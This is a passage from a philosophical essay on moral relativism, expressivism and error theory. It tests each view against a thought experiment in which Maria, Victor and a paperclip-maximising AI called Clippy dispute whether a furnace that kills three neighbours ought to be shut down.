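Harman drew this comparison in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), published in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015). He thought that morality arises when the members of a group implicitly agree, meaning that each intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well. They need not have discussed the agreement, and they may be unable to say exactly what they have agreed to. Harman points out that members of an orchestra are often in this position.

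Harman's relativism applies only to what he calls inner judgements, such as that someone ought to do something or that it was wrong of him to do it. These judgements imply that the person has reasons to act and that the speaker endorses those reasons. Harman does not extend the theory to judgements that a man is evil or an institution is unjust.

Harman thinks that telling someone they morally ought not to do something implies that our moral considerations carry some weight with them. Suppose that intelligent beings from outer space land on Earth and do not care at all whether they hurt us. Harman thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to attack. We would call them terrible enemies and fight back. His second example is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to respect the "family" and despise everybody else. The employee has to kill a bank manager, Bernard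 Ortcutt, and our moral arguments only make him laugh. We can call him a criminal and send the police. We can even say that he ought to use the back door, meaning that this would be the efficient way in. But Harman considers it a misuse of language to say that he morally ought not to kill Ortcutt, because our moral considerations carry no weight with him.

Similarly, Harman thinks "It was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" sounds too weak, because the considerations we would appeal to seem to have had no power to move Hitler. Harman does not think the size of the crime explains this, since inner judgements about Stalin sound more natural if we imagine him killing millions in anguish to prevent something worse.

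Many people would readily say that the killer ought not to shoot Ortcutt. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman describes giving his students a version of the first case, in which Martians have "no reason whatsoever" to spare us. Some students answer that the Martians ought to spare us anyway, and that they have a moral reason to. When Harman reminds them that he stipulated no reason at all, they say they thought he meant no reason of self-interest. He takes this as strong evidence that they are not relativists. Nothing in the example shows that these students are mistaken. In 1975 Harman openly assumed that reasons come from an agent's goals, desires and intentions, and left the defence of that assumption for another time.

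He had a separate argument for bringing in agreements. Most people think a doctor must not cut up one patient to save five others, so they seem to regard harming as worse than failing to help. Sympathy alone would not explain this. But suppose that rich and poor people had to settle on rules. Everyone would gain from a strong rule against harm, but the rich would expect to give most of the help, so they would hold out for a weaker rule about helping. This plausibly explains how our morality came to have this feature, though the explanation could be true even if "ought" did not refer to any agreement.

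### The speaker's outlook and the speaker's end

Speaker relativism, the theory of the American philosopher James Dreier, does not require the agreement. It treats "wrong" as an indexical, a word like "I" or "yesterday" that picks out different things depending on who says it and when. *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement* (Dreier 2009) distinguishes a word's character, the rule that a competent speaker knows, from its content, what the word picks out on a given occasion. The rule for "I" is that it refers to whoever is speaking. The rule for "wrong" is that it refers to whatever the speaker's moral system marks as wrong. That system may be her present outlook or, in another version of the theory, the outlook she would have under ideal conditions for thinking.

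Relativism is attractive mainly because it explains judgement internalism. People are usually moved by their own moral judgements, as we would expect if "wrong" refers to whatever acts the speaker disapproves of.

According to Stephen Finlay's end-relational theory, an "ought" is completed by an end. Roughly, to say that somebody ought to do something is to say that it is needed for some end, which the speaker often leaves unstated. A chess teacher who says that you ought to protect your queen means that you need to protect it in order to win. In *Beyond Normativity*, Finlay (2024) argues that everyday uses like this are basic and that the moral "ought" derives from them, whereas many philosophers think the moral "ought" is a different and more important word. He thinks that philosophers have confused what a thought is about with the motivated perspective of the person who has it.

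To compare the theories, suppose that Tom runs the furnace for Victor, who has promised a customer 10,000 paperclips by morning and cares about nothing else. As before, running the furnace all night will fill the order but kill three neighbours, while stopping at midnight will save them but leave the order unfilled. Tom lives in the village and works for Victor, and he intends to honour the shared understandings in both places. The table shows what "Tom ought to shut the furnace down at midnight" would mean if Maria said it and if Victor said it.

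| What completes "ought" | Said by Maria | Said by Victor |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement | Given the villagers' understanding that they won't endanger each other, Tom has most reason to shut it down. True. | Given the understanding at work that orders get filled, Tom has most reason to shut it down. False. |
| The speaker's moral system | Maria's moral system requires Tom to shut it down. True. | Victor's moral system requires Tom to shut it down. False. |
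| An end | Tom needs to shut it down if the neighbours are to live. True. | Tom needs to shut it down if the order is to be filled. False. |

So on all three theories Victor can truly deny the very sentence that Maria truly asserts.

The theories give different results if Clippy replaces Tom at the furnace. For Harman, an inner judgement depends on attitudes that the agent shares with the speaker, and Clippy shares none with Maria. She could say that it is terrible for Clippy to run the furnace all night, but not that Clippy ought to stop. On Dreier's theory, she can say that Clippy ought to stop, because only her own moral system matters. She can also say this on Finlay's theory, because Clippy needs to shut the furnace down if the neighbours are to live.

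### Getting disagreement back

Maria and Victor sound as if they disagree, and Dreier thinks any theory has to respect that appearance. If he says that withdrawing from Iraq is not wrong and his friend Alastair says it is, they are disagreeing, or at least both mean to be. But two people do not disagree when one says "I live in Colorado" and the other says "I do not live in Colorado". If what "wrong" refers to depends on the speaker, as it does with "I", then Dreier and Alastair don't disagree either.

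*Moral Subjectivism* (2003), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, adds a test from grammar. If Jack points at a building and says that he lives there, and Jill says "So do I" while pointing at the Ritz, she has said that she lives where Jack is pointing. Suppose that Brian says murder is wrong and a bigot replies, "So is homosexuality." If "wrong" were an ordinary indexical like "there", the bigot would have said that Brian disapproves of homosexuality, which is plainly not what he meant. This test is less of a problem for Harman's comparison with "large", because we can say "That flea is large, and so is that elephant" and change the standard halfway through.

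Harman can explain many moral disputes as disputes within an agreement, where people who have accepted the same principles disagree about what those principles require in a new case, or find that the principles conflict. He imagines a society in which everyone, including the slaves, accepts hereditary slavery. The society's other principles imply that nobody should own slaves, but a myth that slaves are less than human hides the conflict. Someone who exposes the myth can truly say, by the society's own standards, that the owners ought to free their slaves. In a second society, nothing in the agreement counts against slavery. Harman thinks it would be inappropriate to say that the owners in this society were morally wrong to keep slaves, though we could still call the society unjust. He doubts that such a society is likely, since there is something arbitrary about treating people differently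 because of how they were born, and people want their attitudes to be coherent.

When people really have different moral frameworks, Harman accepts that both may be right. If a vegetarian says eating meat is wrong and someone with another framework says it isn't, he counts both statements as true. He compares this with motion. A man sitting in his office on Earth is not moving relative to the room but is moving relative to an observer on Saturn. People made true statements about motion before anybody realised it was relative, and he thinks people who believe in absolute morality likewise make true moral statements.

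Dreier suggests a partial defence. Two people in different places can disagree about whether something is "here" if they are talking about an area that includes them both. Similarly, Maria and her brother might argue about what is right by the standards they share. This would not help Maria and Victor, whose standards give opposite answers about the furnace. Dreier admits that all such defences together would still leave some of the problem unsolved.

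Björnsson and Finlay (2010), in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, offer a more general answer. Contextualism is the view that what we say with a word like "ought" depends on the context, and they think it depends on both a standard or end and a body of information. They first illustrate the role of information with a well-known example. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, A or B, and water is rising. A rescuer who doesn't know which shaft they are in can block only one. Blocking the shaft they are in will save all ten, blocking the other will drown all ten, and blocking neither will drown exactly one. Since the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five people on average and blocking neither saves nine, so he concludes that he ought to block neither.

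An adviser has better information. On her evidence, blocking A would save nine, while blocking B or neither would save an average of five. She tells him he ought to block A. If each "ought" depended only on the speaker's own information, both statements would be true, and it would be puzzling how her advice could answer his question.

Björnsson and Finlay reply that the rescuer's main interest was always in saving the miners, not in what follows from his present information. She wants to save them too, so both want him to act on the best information available. When she says "No, you're wrong", she is using what she knows to reject the plan he recommended, and is no longer interested in whether he drew the right conclusion from what he knew. We often respond like this. If Fred says he was told that Barney stole the money, and Wilma says "No, you're wrong", she usually means that Barney didn't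 steal it.

They propose a parallel solution for people with different standards. Maria can say "You're wrong" to Victor because she judges Tom's options by her own standard and opposes what Victor recommends. The parallel is imperfect because the rescuer and his adviser share a goal, so better information should bring them to the same plan. Maria and Victor could know everything about the furnace and still recommend opposite things. They disagree in attitude, meaning that their preferences or plans cannot both be satisfied, whatever they believe.

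McKenna, in *Disagreeing about 'ought'*, objects that a clash of recommendations does not explain everything people say. If Frank says that he loves haggis, Stephen can reply, "No way! Haggis is disgusting," but it would be bizarre for him to reply, "What you said is false." Yet the adviser can naturally tell the rescuer that what he said is false. Björnsson and Finlay could say that the adviser is rejecting some other claim, such as that the rescuer ought to block neither shaft given the adviser's information. McKenna answers that this is not what they say the two disagree about, so their account of the disagreement still doesn't explain the adviser's remark. McKenna concentrates on information but thinks that similar problems arise for standards.

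A relativist could reply that ordinary speakers don't realise their moral words depend on a standard, just as people once didn't realise that motion was relative. Maria would then be making an understandable mistake when she tells Victor that what he said is false. This position is coherent, but it partly gives up Björnsson and Finlay's aim of showing that contextualism fits the way we talk.

Other relativists deny that Maria and Victor say different things. According to what the philosopher Max Kölbel calls genuine relativism, one asserts the proposition that the other denies, so they have something to disagree about, but that proposition is true relative to Maria's standards and false relative to Victor's. It is hard to see what it means for a proposition to be true relative to someone's standards, however, and Dreier argues that the theory doesn't solve the problem. Still others say that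 people like Maria and Victor are negotiating over how to use a word.

### Is the fixed-subject view relativism too?

Yudkowsky denies that he is a relativist. Like Harman, he thinks an alien with other aims need not be mistaken about morality, but he says this is because the alien isn't talking about morality. His readers pressed him on this difference in the comments on *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*. The post argues that his supposed realism behaves just like anti-realism, because we would have no reason to expect aliens to discover our list of good things, and they would not change their own list on learning where ours came from.

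The discussion turned to the Babyeaters, imagined aliens who eat their young. Yudkowsky said that if a computer translated one of their words as "morality", the translation would be wrong. Once the confusion was cleared up, they and we would agree about both what is moral and what is "babyeating". A commenter asked why we should then do what we prefer rather than what they prefer, and said the honest answer was "because that's what we prefer". Yudkowsky answered instead, "Because children shouldn't die, they should live and be happy and have fun." He pointed out that this answer doesn't mention human beings. In his view, human nature explains why such considerations move us but doesn't make saving a child right.

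This is a good distinction, but a relativist can draw it too. Dreier supposes that his friend Alastair is a utilitarian. When Alastair calls an act permissible, he attributes to it the property that no alternative would produce more happiness. That property has nothing to do with Alastair. His outlook explains why his word "permissible" refers to that property, but he would justify the act by talking about happiness.

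The example of the pill that makes you want to kill doesn't distinguish the two theories either. Dreier's moral systems assign verdicts in every possible situation, including those in which the speaker has changed. If Maria says today that killing would still be wrong after she took the pill, the truth of her claim depends on her present moral system, which counts killing in that situation as wrong. So a speaker relativist can also hold that the pill would not make murder right.

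David Lewis discussed a similar device in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. This seems to imply that other things would have been values if our dispositions had been different. We can avoid that implication by *rigidifying*, which means tying the word "value" to our actual dispositions, even when we talk about situations in which we have others. Lewis thought this makes the worry harder to express but doesn't remove it. If we had been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, we would have tied the word to *those* dispositions in the same way. We would then have spoken truly in calling seasickness a value, and in one good sense we would have meant the same by "value" as we do now.

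The same reasoning applies to real people. The function Yudkowsky identifies with rightness belongs to one person at one moment. Rigidifying keeps Maria's meaning constant when she imagines changing, but it doesn't make Victor mean the same as she does. If he would care only about paperclip orders even after ideal reflection, his "right" refers to a different function, so the fixed-subject view gives the same result here as Dreier's theory.

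Another commenter applied Yudkowsky's remark about translation to people, to show how awkward it could be. A defender of slavery might say that he and the abolitionists were not disagreeing about morality, because morality was about the proper relationship between the races and the abolitionists were merely talking about "abolitionism". That sounds absurd, and Yudkowsky would certainly reject it, but his reply depends on a claim about human psychology. He thinks that human beings have very nearly the same function and that defenders of slavery were wrong about what it required.

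### Would human values converge?

Yudkowsky defends that claim in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) with an argument about sexual reproduction. Complicated biological machinery needs many genes that work together. Suppose a mental faculty needs six genes, each carried by one person in ten. Because children inherit a mixture of their parents' genes, only about one person in a million would have all six, so natural selection would have little chance to favour the complete set. The genes have to spread one after another, each relying on others that nearly everyone already has. We should therefore expect complicated mental machinery to be nearly universal, with mostly small differences between individuals. Yudkowsky adds that people in every known culture tell stories, make promises and show fear or anger with the same facial expressions.

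The argument makes it unlikely that Victor was born with a complicated alien morality, but it doesn't show that he and Maria would agree after reflection. Nearly everyone is born able to learn a language, but some of us learn Spanish and others Hungarian. A shared ability to acquire moral values might likewise lead to different values. The argument also allows for simple differences between people. Some feel much less sympathy than others, and a missing or weak concern might greatly change someone's final values.

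The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses Yudkowsky's reasoning against him. Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile, so a powerful agent that pursued nearly the right values could produce a worthless future. In one of his examples, people never get bored and repeat a single perfect experience forever. In another, people live in machines that give them wonderful experiences but no contact with reality. Carlsmith has friends who think such futures would be good. If they still thought so after reflection, they would be to Yudkowsky roughly what Clippy is to us.

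Small differences in moral theory could have large effects if somebody had the power to remake the universe. Carlsmith gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want to eliminate suffering. They agree about most everyday matters, but the classical utilitarians would ultimately aim for a universe full of bliss and the negative utilitarians for an empty one. He compares moral theories to train lines that run together through the middle of a city and end up far apart, an image he borrows from the writer Scott Alexander.

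Yudkowsky also says that reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its goals, so an AI that reflects on its values could settle on any of a great many. Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't apply to people, who also start out with messy and conflicting motives. Humans start closer to each other than to AIs, but nobody has shown that they start close enough to agree on reflection. Carlsmith calls the claim that they would agree a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". The evolutionary argument offers some support for this claim, but it only addresses the mental machinery people start with, not where reflection would take them.

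He does not conclude that we are all paperclip maximisers to each other. He questions several assumptions that lead towards that conclusion, and thinks that a great many people would produce a future far better than one full of paperclips. His test is also stricter than the one people must pass to be talking about the same thing when they discuss morality. Bob and Sally, for instance, needed functions that agreed about abortion, not about how to design a universe.

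This may be enough for most everyday arguments. Nearly everybody's values, if thought through, would probably condemn killing three neighbours to fill an order for paperclips. If Victor's would too, he is mistaken about the furnace. The fixed-subject view is least secure where people have argued carefully for a long time without agreeing, for example about whether a blissful life in a machine would be a good one. In such disputes, it is hard to tell whether one side is mistaken or the two sides mean different things by "good".

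Lewis thought that we make moral claims without first deciding how many people they cover. When someone calls a thing good, she may be claiming that all of humanity would value it on reflection. If that is too broad, she may be claiming this only of nearly everyone alive today, then of herself and the person she is talking to, and finally of herself alone. She makes the broadest claim she can defend. If Lewis was right, Maria can tell Victor that he is wrong without knowing how far human values would converge, but how broad a claim she has truly made may depend on that convergence.

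## Expressivism and error theory: practical force as essential to morality

For Lewis, how broadly Maria's claim applies depends on how far other people's values would converge with hers. Expressivists think she can disagree with Victor, and even with Clippy, however little their values overlap with hers. In their view, when she calls an act wrong, she is taking a stand against it rather than describing it. Error theorists think she is describing a demand that applies to everyone, whatever they want. But they think no such demands exist, so what she says is false.

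Expressivists and error theorists both complain that externalists leave out morality's practical force, but they mean different things by it. Expressivists doubt that someone who calls an act wrong but has nothing at all against it is making a moral judgement. Error theorists are concerned with the person who performs the act. If running the furnace all night is wrong, they say, whoever is running it must have a reason to stop, even if stopping would serve none of his aims.

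### Disagreement without a shared subject

In the 1930s and 1940s, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson developed emotivism, an early form of expressivism. He thought we use moral words much as we use "Hooray!" or "Be kind", to express our feelings and influence other people's. He concluded that some moral disputes may have no rational resolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, this was apparently why Yale denied him tenure just after the Second World War.

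Stevenson began by distinguishing two kinds of disagreement. If Smith thinks his and Jones's wedding anniversary is in June and Jones thinks it is in July, they have a *disagreement in belief*, because they cannot both be right. If they want to dine together, but Smith wants a restaurant with music and Jones wants a quiet one, they have a *disagreement in attitude*, because they cannot both get what they want. In another example, a boy called John agrees with his mother about the dangers of football but wants to play anyway. Stevenson added that people disagree only if at least one of them wants or needs to bring their beliefs or attitudes into line.

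Most moral disputes involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. When a union asks for higher wages and the company refuses, they may also disagree about how much prices have risen or how much the company earns. But Stevenson thought that attitudes determine which of these beliefs matter and when the argument is over. If both sides came to favour the same wage, they could stop arguing even if they still disagreed about how much prices had risen.

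Stevenson tried to show that attitudes are essential by imagining a man who becomes fully convinced that what he did was wrong and, for that very reason, is more in favour of doing it again. Stevenson thought we would be puzzled at first, then decide that the man was mocking conventional morality and really thought the act was all right. An externalist can take the man at his word, so the example will persuade mainly those already inclined towards internalism.

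If Stevenson is right, Maria and Clippy disagree, although Yudkowsky says they don't. They agree about the fumes, the deaths, the paperclips and even which act people call right, but Maria wants the furnace shut down and Clippy wants it kept running. The paperclip maximiser and the pencil maximiser also disagree, provided that one of them has a motive to change the other's aims. Cognitivists find such cases hard because they have to identify a single question that both parties are answering, whereas Stevenson needs only two attitudes that cannot both be satisfied.

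However, the expressivist has more trouble with the Clippy that misread the moral arguments and concluded that running the furnace all night was right. A cognitivist can say that this Clippy has an ordinary false belief, which Maria disagrees with. But the conclusion doesn't incline Clippy towards anything, so the expressivist has to say that it isn't a moral judgement, and that Clippy is at most mistaken about what people like Maria would call right.

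### Planning for Clippy's situation

Allan Gibbard, whose ideally coherent Caligula appeared earlier, replaced Stevenson's attitudes with plans. *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (Gibbard 2007) starts from the idea that natural selection gave us the ability to keep track of our surroundings. But knowing where a lion is doesn't help an animal that then walks up to it, so we also have to settle what to do. Gibbard proposes that thinking one ought to do something is, roughly, planning to do it. A complete scientific account of a man who helps a stranger would include the man's conclusion that he ought to help, but no fact about whether he was correct. Gibbard doesn't infer that there must be some further, mysterious fact, because the man's question was whether to help, and he answered it by deciding.

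We can also plan for situations that we will never be in. Gibbard mentions planning for being Brutus on the Ides of March, the day Julius Caesar was killed. Similarly, when Maria thinks that Clippy ought to shut the furnace down at midnight, she is planning to shut it down if she is ever in Clippy's situation. Clippy plans to keep the furnace running in that situation. So they disagree about what to do in it, even though neither has a false belief about it.

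Dreier explains that, on Gibbard's theory, an agent's situation includes any feature of the agent that is relevant to what to do, such as being in an angry mood. Even if Clippy's situation includes wanting only paperclips, Maria doesn't have to plan to make paperclips in that situation, because Gibbard distinguishes what we *would* decide under certain conditions, which is a question for psychology, from what *to* do under them. Maria can predict that she would run the furnace all night if she had Clippy's aims, and still be against doing so in that case. Gandhi takes the same attitude to what he would do after swallowing the murder pill.

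Yudkowsky says that Clippy doesn't think anything about what it ought to do, because it only calculates numbers of paperclips. Gibbard says that beings who think and reason about what to do answer questions about what they ought to do, at least implicitly, when they decide. By that standard, Clippy reaches an "ought" conclusion whenever it finishes its calculations and chooses an act. Yudkowsky could answer that the machine just goes on to perform the act with the highest number, without further thought. A thermostat also acts without further thought, and nobody supposes that it has views about what it ought to do. But Clippy compares plans, prepares for contingencies and revises its plans when it learns more, so it is hard to deny that it has plans.

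Even so, Gibbard's account doesn't imply that Clippy disagrees with Maria about *morality*. He treats moral judgements as a kind of "ought" judgement about feelings. To think an act morally wrong is roughly to think that it warrants guilt in the person who did it and resentment in others. Someone who resents you for taking the last piece of cake may reflect that you had as much right to it as he did, and his resentment may fade. Gibbard compares this with carrying out a plan about what to feel, though we can't choose our feelings as we choose our actions. Clippy presumably feels neither guilt nor resentment and has no plans about when to feel them. So it disagrees with Maria about what to do, but has no view on whether the act is morally wrong.

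Gibbard's account also raises a difficulty for the fixed-subject view. He imagines a father on a riverbank after two canoes have capsized. The father can rescue his own daughter from the far canoe or two strangers' children from the near one, but not all three. Suppose we discovered that we would judge, under ideal conditions, that he ought to rescue his daughter. Gibbard thinks we could reasonably conclude that he ought to, but not from psychology alone, because in calling the conditions ideal we have already planned to trust judgements made under them. The same applies to Arbital's machine, which reports what you would think about eating cows after long reflection. On Gibbard's account, its report settles what you ought to do only if you accept that such reflection should be trusted. Arbital says that the connection between such reflection and what is right is part of the meaning of "right",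 which Gibbard denies.

### Conflicts that are not disagreements

People often want conflicting things without disagreeing. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2017), in *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, describe two badminton players who both want to win and plan to. Only one of them can, but it would be odd to say that they disagree. Stevenson can exclude this case, since neither player need want to change the other's attitude. But making disagreement depend on that desire is too strict. Suppose Maria stopped caring about Clippy's aims and just tried to cut the power, while Clippy had no use for her agreement. On Stevenson's account, they would no longer disagree.

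Gibbard has a better answer to the badminton case. Each player plans to try to win, whichever side of the net she is on, so they have the same plan. Gibbard can also explain disagreements between people who don't get in each other's way. In an example from Dreier, you and I both have headaches, and there is one dose of painkiller left. You think people ought to put up with pain, and I think they ought to take medicine. We disagree, but I can take the painkiller and you can go without, so we can both act on our views. We would be in conflict if we *agreed* that each of us ought to grab it.

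But people with different plans may not be disagreeing. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer imagine Linda, who plans never to have an abortion, and Isha, who doesn't rule it out. Each can carry out her plan without hindering the other. Gibbard admitted that this might look like a difference in personal characteristics, such as hair colour. He answered that we benefit from treating such differences as disagreements, because we work out how to live together. We can learn from someone whose plan differs from ours, just as chess players learn from each other's strategy. He accepted, however, that if two people had no way left to work towards agreement, there would be no point in treating their difference as a disagreement.

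This is a large concession in Clippy's case. Maria can't expect to learn from Clippy how to live, and nothing Clippy learned from her would change its aim. If disagreement depends on the benefits of thinking together, she and Clippy may not disagree, and expressivists would lose the case that looked easiest for them. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer reject the concession, since Linda and Isha seem to disagree however closed their minds are. But their own proposal ties disagreement to a shared project, which also excludes Clippy unless it is bound by some project it didn't choose.

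Dreier tries to keep the disagreement by suggesting that two people may count as disagreeing when neither could add the other's attitude to her own without becoming incoherent. Preferences can be incoherent, as when someone would rather take the last dumpling than leave it, would rather be polite than rude, and realises that taking it would be rude. Maria couldn't adopt Clippy's plan for Clippy's situation without giving up her own, even if they never spoke again. Dreier says he has no satisfying explanation of why preferences have to be coherent, but his suggestion at least shows how Maria and Clippy could have incompatible attitudes without needing to learn from each other.

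### Moral sentences after "if"

A second objection is about grammar. Consider this argument:

1. If Clippy ought not to run the furnace past midnight, Tom ought not to help it.
2. Clippy ought not to run the furnace past midnight.
3. So Tom ought not to help it.

Someone who asserts the second sentence may be expressing a plan. But the same words occur in the "if" clause of the first sentence, which a person can accept without having any plan about the furnace. The argument is obviously valid, but it would not be if the words meant one thing on their own and another after "if", just as an argument that switches between two meanings of "bank" is invalid. Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem, after Peter Geach, who raised it in the 1960s and credited the underlying point to the German logician Gottlob Frege.

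Gibbard's solution uses *hyperplans*. A hyperplan is an imaginary plan that settles what to do in every possible situation. Nobody has one, but we can describe a person's state of mind by saying which hyperplans it rules out. For the argument about the furnace, we need only four kinds:

| In Clippy's situation | In Tom's situation | Ruled out by |
|---|---|---|
| Run it | Help | Sentence 2 |
| Run it | Refuse | Sentence 2 |
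| Stop | Help | Sentence 1 |
| Stop | Refuse | Neither |

Anyone who accepts the first two sentences has ruled out every hyperplan on which Tom helps, so she cannot coherently reject the conclusion. The words "Clippy ought not to run the furnace" mean the same thing in both places, because they always pick out the hyperplans on which one stops.

Dreier found a gap in this elegant solution by looking at the word "not". Suppose we deny that Judith thinks you ought to write an invitation by hand. She may have no view, perhaps because she has never heard of etiquette. She may think you ought *not* to write it by hand. Or she may have considered the question and decided that either way is fine. It is easy to describe a plan to write by hand, a plan not to, or the lack of any plan, but none of these amounts to thinking that both ways are permissible. Thinking handwriting is optional differs from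 being undecided, because Judith would then have to change her mind, rather than just make it up, to conclude that handwriting is required.

Gibbard answers in his lecture that to think an act is okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it. Dreier likewise suggests that Judith may be indifferent, which is a settled attitude. Someone who likes two brands of cola equally isn't undecided between them the way she might be between cola and water on a hot day.

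That may be enough to distinguish Judith's possible states of mind, but expressivists still have to explain why two such states conflict. Dreier invents the sentence "It is throbby in here", which people may assert when they have a headache. We could use the same kind of formal apparatus to represent "It is throbby" and "It is not throbby" as contradictory. But if you have a headache and I don't, we still don't disagree about anything. The reply to the Frege-Geach problem therefore depends on the reply to the badminton case, because hyperplans can show how moral arguments work only if differences in plan, unlike differences in headache, are already disagreements.

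### Mackie's objective prescriptions

Error theorists avoid the Frege-Geach problem because they agree with realists that moral judgements are beliefs. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), Mackie argued that when people call an act wrong, they usually take themselves to be reporting an objective prescription, a fact that by itself requires people to act in certain ways, whatever they want. They mean more than that they dislike the act or that it breaks a local rule. Mackie then argued that no such facts exist.

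Mackie's best-known argument for the second step is that such facts would be very strange. Anybody acquainted with an objectively good thing would pursue it, because the demand to pursue it would somehow be built into the thing. We know of nothing else like that, and we would need an equally strange ability to detect it. Mackie also argued that moral codes differ so much between societies because people come to approve of the way of life they already have. He thought this explained the differences better than the idea that some societies perceive objective values more clearly than others.

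Mackie thought it mattered whether objective values exist, even if people would behave the same either way. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare had argued that there was no real difference between a world with objective values and a world without them. In a passage quoted in *J. L. Mackie*, a page of excerpts from his work, Mackie answers that something backs up people's concern for things only in the world with objective values. He compares this with the difference between a world that contains material objects and one that contains only minds with the same experiences.

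Gibbard replies to Mackie that we don't need to find any "to-be-doneness" in the world, because it can be explained as something we contribute when we decide what to do. A Kantian would answer that the demand comes from thick rationality. Mackie's argument also combines two ideas that later error theorists separate: that moral facts would *move* everyone who knew about them, and that they would give everyone a *reason*. Clippy is a direct counterexample only to the first.

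In *The Myth of Morality* (2001), Richard Joyce relies on the second idea. He argues that moral judgements imply that people have reasons to comply regardless of what they want, and that there are no such reasons, since our reasons depend on our desires and interests. He compares morality with the Polynesian concept of *tapu*, which outsiders could not adopt without believing in a kind of pollution that passes from one thing to another. Someone who doesn't believe in that pollution should say that nothing is tapu, rather than that a few things are tapu in some milder sense. Joyce suggests that moral talk might still be useful as a sort of fiction.

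Jonas Olson's version, in *Moral Error Theory* (2014), is more precise about which reasons are the problem. Olson thinks that moral claims imply *irreducibly normative* reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an act in a way we can't explain in terms of rules, roles or desires. He finds this relation too strange to believe in. He still accepts that a chess player has a reason to move her bishop diagonally, because this just means that the rules require it, and that a thirsty man has a reason to drink, if this means that drinking would satisfy his desire. Unlike Joyce, he recommends that we keep our moral beliefs in everyday life and remember only when we are doing philosophy that they are false.

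On this view, Maria and Victor can disagree about the furnace because Maria believes that morality requires shutting it down and Victor might believe that morality requires keeping it running. Both beliefs are false, as they would be if two people disagreed about the colour of a ghost. Clippy may be the only party with no false moral beliefs, either because it has no views on morality or because it accepts Olson's error theory.

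Error theory has an obvious drawback. Kahn notes in *An Erroneous Argument for Error Theory* that error theorists must accept that it is not true that the Holocaust was morally problematic. Christopher Cowie had argued that rival theories are not much better off, because any set of moral principles has some implausible results, for example in puzzles about runaway trolleys. Kahn replies that these clashes aren't comparable, because ordinary moral judgement offers little guidance on elaborate trolley cases and a great deal on the Holocaust. Olson can soften error theory's result a little by denying that an act is permissible just because it isn't wrong. According to him, "torture is not wrong" normally *suggests* that torture is allowed, but an error theorist can deny both that torture is wrong and that it is allowed.

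### Is the mistake part of the meaning?

Even if Mackie was right that there are no objective prescriptions, moral claims are false only if they imply that such prescriptions exist. People have many mistaken beliefs about things they can correctly identify. For example, people who thought whales were fish still made true statements about whales.

Stephen Finlay uses this kind of distinction against Mackie and Joyce in *The Error in the Error Theory* (2008). Many speakers may believe that morality has authority over everyone, but he denies that this belief is part of what they say when they call something wrong. *The Pragmatics of Normative Disagreement* (Finlay 2014) applies his end-relational theory to normative disputes. On that theory, Maria's "ought" is relative to an unstated end, so what she says about Clippy can be true even if Clippy is wholly indifferent.

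Error theorists reply that people don't talk as if an end were involved. When Victor says that he doesn't care about the neighbours, Maria doesn't withdraw her claim or add "if you want them to live". Finlay explains the omission as a way of putting pressure on the listener. By speaking as though Victor shared her concern, Maria shows that she expects him to. This seems true of many arguments. A parent who tells a child "You mustn't hit her" isn't asking him to consider whether he shares the end.

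The evidence from ordinary speakers is mixed. Harman's students, who insisted that the Martians had a moral reason to spare us, seem to believe in the sort of reason that Joyce rejects. But Foot decided in 1972 that a man might have no reason to be just, and she still called such men villains. Joyce could say that she was using the word in a new sense, but nobody at the time seems to have had trouble understanding her. It is much harder to imagine someone who stopped believing in magic but kept sincerely calling her neighbours witches.

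Lewis thought that the question might not have a definite answer. He said that Mackie is right strictly speaking, because genuine values would have to meet an impossible condition, but that loosely speaking the word "value" may apply to something that comes close enough to meeting it. Lewis's suggestion is plausible because people's use of "wrong" probably never settled what they would say if they stopped believing in universal reasons. If so, externalists can't show that error theorists have misunderstood the word, and error theorists can't show that everyday moral claims are simply false.

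Scholars also dispute how much of this Mackie himself believed. In *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms*, Lossau argues that Mackie took no position on whether people can make moral judgements without presupposing objective values. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* goes further and interprets him as believing that moral values exist but depend on our own concerns. If either paper is right, Finlay's criticism applies more clearly to Joyce and Olson than to Mackie.

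### Would nihilism move Clippy?

Yudkowsky has a different reply. He considers a nihilist who argues that a true moral argument would have to compel everyone, and that no moral argument compels a paperclip maximiser. He points out that a paperclip maximiser doesn't care about that requirement either, and concludes that the nihilist's argument undermines itself.

This works against some nihilists. Suppose Victor tells Maria that she ought to stop worrying about the neighbours, because no argument for saving them would move every possible mind. He assumes that good advice must move every possible mind. But his own advice wouldn't change Clippy's plans either, so by his own standard Maria can ignore it.

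An error theorist who only describes what moral words mean, by contrast, argues that "wrong" refers to a demand that gives everyone a reason, that there are no such demands, and that therefore nothing is wrong. None of these claims is itself a moral demand, so her standard for moral demands doesn't apply to them. Her argument can be sound even if it changes nobody's behaviour. Clippy could accept it and carry on as before. The New York Review of Books described Mackie's scepticism as "second-order" because he rejected a view about the status of moral values, not the practice of morality.

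Another of Yudkowsky's arguments is more relevant to Joyce and Olson. He thinks that when we discover that our idea of something doesn't quite match reality, we should usually look for the nearest thing that does exist rather than conclude that nothing was ever there. This is close to Lewis's loose way of speaking. Joyce would answer that we didn't do this with tapu. But we did with motion, and morality seems more like motion in one respect. Most of what people care about when they call an act wrong, such as the three deaths next door, is still there after we give up the idea of a demand that binds every mind.

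Suppose Maria is the one at the controls, and a few minutes before midnight Joyce convinces her that nothing is morally wrong. She still has to do something about the furnace, and she shuts it down because she doesn't want the neighbours to die. Joyce would say that she made a decision and that no moral fact was involved. Gibbard would agree about the facts, but he would say that in deciding to shut it down she concluded that she ought to, and that this conclusion is not an error.

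## Do speakers with different moral standards mean the same thing?

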